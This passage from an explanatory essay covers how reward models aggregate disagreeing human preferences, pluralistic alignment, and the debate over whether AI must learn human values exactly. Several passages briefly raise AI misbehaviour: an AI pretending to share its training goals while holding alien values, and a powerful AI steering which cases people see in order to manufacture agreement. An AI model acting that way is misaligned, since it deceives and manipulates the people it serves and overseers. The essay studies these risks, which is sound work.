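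The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed win rates. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every rival, so the order of the scores must match the order of the totals. Ranking by these totals is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. With 100 voters, A gets 120 points, B 140 and C 40.

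This brings the known problems of the Borda count. If nobody had written C, judges would have compared only A and B, and A would have won. Judges can also gain by lying. If the 60 percent claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

Choices also record the direction of a preference but not its strength. Suppose the 60 percent would give A 10 points and B 2, while the 40 percent would give B 10 and A 0. A then has the higher average, by 6 to 5.2. If the 60 percent would instead give B 9 points, B has the higher average, by 9.4 to 6. Judges would make the same choices in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from choices alone. The order based on choices does match the order of the averages if judges' opinions are spread around the average in the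 same way for every answer.

In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students to say less about a grant for low-income students. The majority finds the information slightly inconvenient, though the minority needs it badly. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the model outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that a judge prefers A becomes

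P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A large σ is a sign that people score the answer very differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a collection in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They did not tell the model which criterion each judge had used. When they trained it on one kind of choice at a time, differences between answers accounted for 89 or 77 percent of the variance in the scores. The figure fell to 53 percent when they trained it on the mixture, a sign that the data left out something that affected the judges' choices.

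They then tested requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these requests. A distributional model did worse, at 32.1 percent, when they ranked answers by average score. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1 percent of each range, the figure fell to 13.4 percent, and the model judged helpfulness almost as well. The benefit came from the decision to give great weight to the least satisfied judges. On the rent question, this decision would favour B, because some judges detest each of the others. Whether the people who detest A deserve that much influence is also open to dispute.

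This test is weak evidence about judges who answer one question by different standards, because its judges had answered two different questions. A bell curve also cannot represent two opposed camps, because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that judges' scores often fall into separate clusters, and tests a model whose score ranges can have several peaks. The ranges had several peaks more often for answers that people disagreed about more.

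### No favourite for most people

Several large collections show how much people's preferences differ. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked them to spend two-thirds of their conversations with language models on their values or on controversial subjects. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer.

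In a sample matched to the US population, the most widely chosen model would be a person's favourite at most 45 percent of the time when shown with three others picked at random, compared with 25 percent by chance. So there was a shared favourite, but most people would have preferred another model. The choice of voters also mattered. Letting 100 white Americans pick a model appeared to serve the whole population better on average than letting a representative group of 100 Americans pick one, but it left non-white Americans worse off.

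PRISM generally had one person judge the answers to each request, so it rarely shows people disagreeing about the same answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between the same prepared answers to 60 everyday requests. For a user struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might offer the comfort of faith and another secular advice. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, although the average person was near the middle.

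Zhang, Milli and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, and they covered the preferences of only 41 percent of the participants. A set of four answers written in the usual way included a traditional one 15 percent of the time. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 percent.

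The range of answers that judges see limits what they can teach a reward model. If no model ever writes answer A to the tenant's question, every judge will choose B over C, and the data will look unanimous even though the 60 percent never had a chance to choose A, their favourite. In training experiments, standard methods hardly moved a chatbot towards any of the four values tested when the answers came from the usual sources, including PRISM. With the more varied answers, the retrained chatbots beat the originals on the chosen value about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Another model acted as the judge in these experiments, so they test whether a chatbot can learn a preference from the answers, not how people would choose. The researchers used the method that produces more varied answers for Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 human comparisons. It includes 2,582 requests that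 were each judged by at least ten people.

### Do reward models notice a split?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of answers. MultiPref has four judges per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Not counting the mildest splits, judges disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

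Few of these disagreements looked like disputes over contested concepts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of them and found that the answer's length was a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Layout, taste and vague requests were also common factors. Disagreement over whether to comply or refuse was a factor in only 5 percent of the MultiPref cases and 4 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Combining all these choices into one score mixes a person's liking for short answers with their view of what is harmful.

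The researchers may have been too quick to conclude that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in 74 percent of those where they had first called one answer much better. If these people had settled views and their choices changed only because they sometimes strayed from them, they did so about 20 percent of the time. Four judges who shared one view and strayed that often would split on 59 percent of pairs, more than the judges in MultiPref did. The sample was tiny and the answers were of a different kind from those in MultiPref, but finding a sensible reason for a split afterwards doesn't show that the judges would split the same way again. *RLHF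 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices express no underlying preference at all.

Ordinary reward models, which give each answer one score, did not detect disagreement among raters. Between a pair of answers that had seriously divided people and a pair on which they agreed, the gap in scores identified the divided pair at most 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. One cause is that a small gap can mean either that everyone finds two answers equally good or that half the judges love one and half love the other. Models that learned a range of scores identified the divided pair 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 65 percent on HelpSteer2. This is enough to flag some disputed answers for a closer look, but far from reliable.

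### Three kinds of pluralism

A single score settles disagreements between raters without anyone deciding how, so some researchers want developers to choose the target openly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets, called Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

An *Overton-pluralistic* chatbot gives all the reasonable answers, as answer B does for the rent. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public considers acceptable. The tenant and the landlord can both accept such an answer and still disagree about the rent. Developers still have to decide what counts as reasonable. If they include any view held by at least a quarter of the public, the answer will cover the view of the 30 percent who called the rent increase fair, but a threshold of a third would exclude it. Sorensen and colleagues also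 warn of false balance, where a chatbot makes weak and strong views look equally well supported. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to cover the range of views, whereas an earlier system had to merge the outputs of several.

A *steerable* chatbot answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. People then don't need to agree when each can have their own answer, as with the style of a story or a prayer. Steering doesn't help when one decision binds everybody. A landlord's chatbot and a tenant's would each support its user, and the two people would still need to settle on one rent. Developers must also choose which perspectives to allow, and steering by a broad label such as nationality can produce a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a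 change in the answers after steering doesn't prove that they represent the perspective faithfully.

A *distributional* chatbot gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Asked for a one-word verdict on the rent, it would say "unfair" in 70 percent of conversations and "fair" in 30 percent. That is useful for simulating an opinion survey, but each tenant would get a verdict at random. The chatbot would also express harmful opinions as often as the population does, and someone must choose the population. Standard training seems to move models away from this target. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of US citizens, using a distance that is zero for a perfect match. For one version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 before preference training and related steps to 0.53 afterward.

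### Counting votes in the open

Developers could also keep a single answer but choose the voting rule deliberately. Here is how several rules would decide the tenant's question when judges rate their satisfaction with each answer from 0 to 10. The 60 percent give A 10, B 2 and C 0, and the other 40 percent give A 0, B 10 and C 9.

| Rule | Winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | A | 60 of 100 judges |
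| Majority against each rival | A | 60 to 40 both times |
| Borda count | B | 140 points to 120 |
| Approval, if judges accept their top two | B | All 100 accept it |
| Highest average satisfaction | A | 6 to 5.2 |
| Highest satisfaction for the worst-off judge | B | 2 to 0 |

Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula that connects the last two rules. If *j*<sub>i</sub> is the satisfaction of judge *i* and there are *n* judges, the value of an answer is

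*w*<sub>α</sub> = ((1/*n*) Σ *j*<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>,

where α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the average, and as α grows it approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off judge. (At α = 1 the formula needs a separate definition.) For the tenant's question, α = 0.5 gives A 3.6 and B 4.5, so even a moderate aversion to inequality changes the winner. The formula requires that one person's 10 mean the same as another's, which is doubtful, and it rewards anyone who exaggerates.

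Approval ratings record only which answers judges would accept, so they can show that judges with different favourites would accept the same answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not. Asked when the country became independent, for instance, some people might think of 1957, when Malaya did, and others of 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three participants judged each of 107 questions, and for 79 percent of the questions at least two answers each had majority approval, whereas a forced choice would have kept only one.

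That 79 percent is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, so some of the disagreement in ordinary comparisons arises only because judges must pick one, but it is weak evidence that the rejected answers reflect distinct cultural outlooks.

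A voting rule settles which answer the chatbot gives, but not who should vote, which answers they can vote for or which rule to use. The table shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Jury learning makes the choice of voters explicit, because a website's owner decides whose predicted votes count. Losing the vote gives judges no new reason to think they were mistaken about the rent, just as the supporters in Gallie's championship could accept that another team held the title and still deny that it was the true champion.

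### Asking the public for rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked members of the public what rules their chatbots should follow. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described its exercise in a 2023 report, *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own, and the company trained a model on the resulting list. In 2025 OpenAI collected people's rankings of answers to contested requests, compared them with its published rules (the Model Spec), and revised some of the rules' wording.

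Anthropic used Polis, a program that groups participants by how they vote. *Habermolt* (2026) credits Polis with showing the structure of a disagreement instead of reducing it to one statement. Developers can use the groups to look for rules that have support on every side. Suppose one group has 70 people and another has 30. If 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second accept a rule, it has 69 percent support overall. A rule that 65 percent of each group accept has 65 percent. But multiplying the two groups' rates ranks the second rule higher, at 0.42 against 0.18.

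If the company chooses to adopt the result, this procedure settles which sentences go into the document. It also favours sentences general enough for people who disagree to accept. In PRISM, participants wrote their own instructions for an ideal chatbot, and harmlessness was one of the main themes. Nearly everyone can endorse a rule against helping people do harm, but the judges who rated the disputed requests about locks and self-harm would still disagree about which requests it forbids. In Rawls's terms, the public would have agreed on a concept and left the conception to whoever trains the model. OpenAI's use of specific answers avoids some of this vagueness but brings back the disagreement and the need for a rule to resolve it.

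### A mediator that drafts for both sides

A Google DeepMind team led by Michael Henry Tessler built the Habermas Machine, a system that looks for statements a divided group will endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Participants write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts group statements. A reward model predicts separately how much each participant would endorse each draft, and a voting rule combines the predictions. Participants then rank the drafts and criticize the winner, and the system revises it.

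*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little more than 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards, so some people had changed their minds. The first drafts represented majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the criticisms gave the minority more than its share.

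*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the objection that a system built to maximize agreement may rest on a misunderstanding of what discussion is for. Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants never speak to each other directly. A participant can therefore endorse a statement without hearing an opponent's reasons in the opponent's own words, although the drafts do force people to consider other views.

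The method suits disputes in which people have overlapping demands. The 70 people who called the rent increase unfair and the 30 who called it fair might all endorse "Landlords should give long-standing tenants plenty of warning before a large increase" without changing their verdicts. Their agreement could settle how much notice the next tenant gets.

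## Human disagreement and the argument that AI must learn values exactly

Developers can change a chatbot when people complain about its answers. Some writers on AI risk worry about a system so powerful that nobody could correct it. They argue that unless its values matched human values almost exactly, the future it created would be nearly worthless. If they are right, disagreement over words like *fair* is a serious problem, because people who disagree have no single set of values for the system to match. But disagreement could also count against the argument, since people with different values mostly live together successfully.

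### One missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving one component out of a powerful agent's values could ruin everything. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or helped anyone. He claims that several omissions would be this bad, not that every omission would.

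Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent machine would not notice the mistake, because it would judge its values by those same values. His standard example is a machine that wants only paperclips. It picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips, even if the result is a dull universe. He also doubts that such a machine would develop boredom. He thinks our taste for novelty is a quirk of evolution, and that most possible agents would explore only while it helped them reach their goals, then repeat the best option they had found.

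Yudkowsky also holds that human value is complex. GreaterWrong's *Complexity of value* defines this to mean that an AI that had to act rightly without learning anything more from people would need goals that take a lot of data to specify. Fragility is a separate claim about how much harm a mistake would do. Yudkowsky says a full defence of fragility would draw on three-quarters of his earlier posts, and the 2009 essay mostly gives examples.

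The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a more general argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Suppose an AI's goal closely matches human values across ordinary options. A weak AI does well because it chooses among those options, but a powerful one searches far more widely, including among strange options on which nobody has compared the goal with human values. The option that scores highest on the goal may be one where the goal no longer matches human values, and it may then be no better for us than an option picked at random. Carlsmith notes that this does not prove that every slightly wrong goal leads to disaster, because the argument's defenders still have to explain when and why the match fails.

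### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that Yudkowsky's examples all remove something completely, so they don't show what happens when an AI gets everything roughly right. A face without a nose looks terrible, but software that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks a person writing down human values from memory could forget boredom in the same way. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009.

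Grace also argues from human disagreement. People would probably still have somewhat different values after any amount of reflection, so human values occupy a region rather than a single point. Even one person might arrive at different values depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside this region, the future it chose should be no worse, on average, than one chosen by some other human. Grace says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether a slightly different concept of justice would be one. On her view, an AI that had learned the reward conception of justice might disappoint people who hold the provision conception, but so might a human ruler who believed in reward.

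Grace accepts that her reply does not cover every case. An AI might pretend to share the goals of its training, and its real values could be far outside the range of human values. She also grants that a future chosen by another person might be vastly worse than one you chose yourself. In that case, she thinks you should worry about problems more general than AI.

The comparison with faces has another weakness. Software that generates faces imitates typical photographs, whereas a powerful AI would look for the option that best meets its goal. The picture that a face detector scores highest may not look like a face. Grace's comparison therefore gives more support to an AI that imitates the choices of decent people than to one that maximizes a learned score for decency. Training a chatbot to earn a higher score from a reward model is closer to the second approach.

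### Where the train lines divide

People's values may seem compatible only because nobody has enough power to pursue them to the limit. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), whose main author is Grace, makes this case against her earlier position. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with systems that efficiently produce pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a terrible loss.

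Both Carlsmith and AI Impacts quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland the lines all run the same way, so it doesn't matter which one you take. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral systems likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, because people built those systems to fit such cases. A machine cannot learn from verdicts on these cases which moral system a judge follows, just as it could not learn from the agreed crimes exactly how much weight a judge gave to provocation.

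Carlsmith asks why the fragility argument should apply to machines but not to people. Some of his friends think that a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of pleasant illusions, would be fine. If they would still think so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are little better than a machine that wants paperclips. Taken to its extreme, the argument would lead each person to trust only their present self, since even reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips.

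The claim that an AI must learn values exactly is hard to reconcile with human disagreement. If small differences in values are ruinous, then people's values are ruinous to one another, and an AI that matched one person exactly would fail everyone else. If the differences between people are tolerable, an AI that differed from each of them by a similar amount might be tolerable too. A defender could reply that people's values are close enough to one another and an AI's would be much further away, but the examples of missing values do not establish this.

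### Two people and twenty units

How much a difference in values matters depends on how value adds up. In an invented example, two people care about two goods, *s* and *d*, and must divide 20 units of resources between the goods, so *s* + *d* = 20. The first person weights *s* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.3, and the second reverses the weights.

If value is *linear*, so that each extra unit counts as much as the last, the first person's value is 0.7*s* + 0.3*d*. They do best by putting all 20 units into *s*. That is worth 14 to them but only 6 to the second person, who could have had 14 by putting everything into *d*. The second person gets 6/14, or 43 percent of their maximum.

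Suppose instead that each good has diminishing returns, with its value growing as the square root of the amount. The first person's value is now 0.7√*s* + 0.3√*d*, and they choose about 16.9 units of *s* and 3.1 of *d*. The second person gets 2.47 from that choice, which is 72 percent of the 3.41 they could have had.

Value might also be a product, *s*<sup>0.7</sup> × *d*<sup>0.3</sup>, so a future without one of the goods is worth nothing. The first person then chooses 14 units of *s* and 6 of *d*, which gives the second person 71 percent of the highest value they could get. The last column of the table shows what the first person gets from an AI that never learned about *d* and spends everything on *s*.

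| How value adds up | First person's choice of *s* and *d* | Worth to the second person | Worth to the first person if an AI ignores *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 and 0 | 43% | 100% |
| Square root | 16.9 and 3.1 | 72% | 92% |
| Product | 14 and 6 | 71% | 0% |

In the product row, Yudkowsky and Grace are both right. Leaving out a good destroys all the value, while getting the weights wrong by as much as these two people differ loses less than a third of it. If people mostly give different weights to the same features, as Gallie supposed, an AI could serve them tolerably well without matching anyone's values exactly, as long as it included every feature. If they disagree about which features count, one person's ideal future could be worth nothing to another.

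The linear row also shows how limited power can hide a disagreement. Suppose *s* can vary only between 9 and 11 units. If the first person chooses 11 units of *s* and 9 of *d*, the second person still gets 92 percent of the best possible within those limits. If the first person has complete control, the second gets only 43 percent. That would fall to 1 percent if the second person's weights were 0.01 on *s* and 0.99 on *d*.

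Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define such percentages in *No Easy Eutopia*. A future is worth 43 percent of the best one if you would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 43 percent chance of the best future and a 57 percent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best future humanity could achieve. By this standard, the first person's ideal future is mostly great for the second person in the bottom two rows but not in the top one.

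They doubt that real values are forgiving. In one of their models, value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only about 7 percent as much as one in the top thousandth. They also argue that if value is linear in resources, a hundred billion happy, free people living in our solar system would achieve almost nothing compared with what humanity could do with the 20 billion galaxies within reach. They admit that a linear view looks fanatical, because it ranks a 0.001 percent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of that happy solar system. Moorhouse adds, in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren.

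Differences in the shape of people's values can make agreement easier. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same pair, describes a case where most people are satisfied with a good life for everyone in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes our galaxy and the minority takes all the others, both get nearly everything they want. Two people with linear values can't do as well, but if they split the 20 units evenly, each gets 71 percent of their best. MacAskill used to estimate that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1 percent of what it could be. After working through arguments about convergence and trade, he now estimates 5 to 10 percent.

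Trade requires each side to control something the other wants, so an AI that controlled everything would have no need to bargain. The case for sharing power therefore fails if one party takes all the power, though it doesn't depend on any one party having exactly the right values.

### Acting only where people's wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had already proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that these idealized people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments and understand themselves perfectly. The AI would then act to the extent that most of them wanted the same things. Yudkowsky meant this target only for builders who were extremely confident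 that they could give an AI such a complicated goal.

For the rent increase, the AI would predict what each of the 100 judges would think under these conditions. Some of the 30 who called it fair may have assumed that the tenant could easily find another flat, and some of the 70 who called it unfair may not have considered whether the landlord's own costs had risen. If 95 of the idealized judges called it unfair, the AI could act on their view. If they still split 70 to 30, it would not take the majority's side. Yudkowsky, quoted in GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote that the AI should then "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself", meaning that it should preserve acceptable options for each side.

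Refusing to decide is difficult because the landlord will collect either the old rent or the new one. The same difficulty arises with the two goods. Suppose there are 4 units of each, which is worth 4 to each person on the linear view. Both people would prefer any division of 20 units, since even the worst division is worth 6 to them. They both want the AI to produce more, but they disagree about what. The AI could let them bargain over the division, but the outcome would then depend on who could hold out longer.

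Even idealized people may agree on very little. Carlsmith calls the claim that they would converge "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after walking 10 metres in any direction, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. Two people might both conclude on reflection that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest. They might also disagree about how to reflect, including which arguments should persuade them and how far they may stray from their original views.

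This assumes that no moral truth exists that would lead people to agree. Forethought thinks agreement is more likely if one does, but suspects that most people would find that truth too alien to want to act on. The comparison with walking also assumes that nothing pulls people in the same direction. Good arguments might, and nobody has yet observed people who have heard them all.

Gallie's account gives some reason for pessimism about agreement, because he thought a respectable argument could convert a wavering supporter without persuading the others. If that were still true of people who knew everything, they would disagree about fairness and democracy, and the wishes they shared would resemble the agreed core of criminal law. Nearly everyone would want the AI not to kill them, and the AI could act on that without deciding what a fair rent is. But Gallie was describing real people with limited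 knowledge, so we can't infer from his account how much idealized people would agree on.

### Cases that change the concept

An AI that learned exactly what today's judges think could still get their later verdicts wrong, because under condition IV of Gallie's account a valued achievement can change in ways that nobody can predict. Gallie describes the speed team as trying for a performance that will make every other style look "not really bowling at all". If the team succeeds, the spectators will judge later matches differently, and a model that was right about every earlier match could be wrong about these.

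Forethought mentions a historical change of this kind, though it uses the case to show how pressure can change beliefs. Plural marriage was a defining practice of the Mormon Church in the 19th century. Under intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A model trained on the judgments of Mormons in 1880 would probably have predicted their verdicts on a good Christian marriage very well but their great-grandchildren's verdicts badly, since the 1880 labels could not have revealed what the government was about to do.

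Some future cases may differ from anything that judges have considered. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss digital beings that have moral status and can multiply much faster than people. If these beings could vote, they would soon be the majority and control most of society, but if they could not, humans might end up owning vast numbers of them. Gallie understood democracy as a tradition that demands more equality, and people on both sides of whether digital beings should vote could claim to be continuing it. A model could predict 95 percent of today's verdicts about voting rules and still have learned nothing about how judges would decide this case, because every voter in its examples was human.

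More labels of the same kind would not fix this, and neither would reading the judges' minds if they have not yet formed a view. A developer might discover the weight a judge already gives to some feature. But if Gallie is right, people form some weights only when they argue about a new case, so nobody can learn those weights in advance. Smart and colleagues similarly criticize current methods for treating people's preferences as if they never changed.

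Smart and colleagues also report a stronger argument by Arvan (2024), who holds that reliable alignment is provably impossible, partly because infinitely many misaligned patterns of behaviour fit any finite set of observations. This argument proves too much, because children also learn about fairness from finitely many examples and rarely grow up with an arbitrary idea of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model extends its examples as people would.

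Image models can do poorly on new cases even when the answers are settled. The models that Peterson and colleagues trained in 2019 did far worse on unfamiliar animals than on ordinary photographs, though still much better than guessing. To test a model of a moral concept, a developer could freeze it, wait for disputes that did not exist when training ended, and compare its answers with those of the judges whose verdicts it learned from. The judges would also have to judge some old cases again, to allow for their own inconsistency.

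An AI that can go back and ask people doesn't need to predict everything in advance. The definition of complexity of value covers only an AI that gets no further information from people, and the openness of contested concepts is a good reason not to build such an AI. If Gallie is right, even a perfect copy of today's values would go out of date. One possible future disaster that Moorhouse and MacAskill list is that the first generation able to make its values permanent might do so without examining them.

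However, asking people can change their answers. Seeing a tally of other people's votes made some of Chen and colleagues' participants waver, and a powerful AI would have far more influence than a tally. Gallie's waverer changed sides because of the performance he happened to see, and an AI seeking agreement could choose which performances people saw and in what order. Its developers would then need more than the verdicts to tell whether people had changed their minds for good reasons or because the AI had arranged it.
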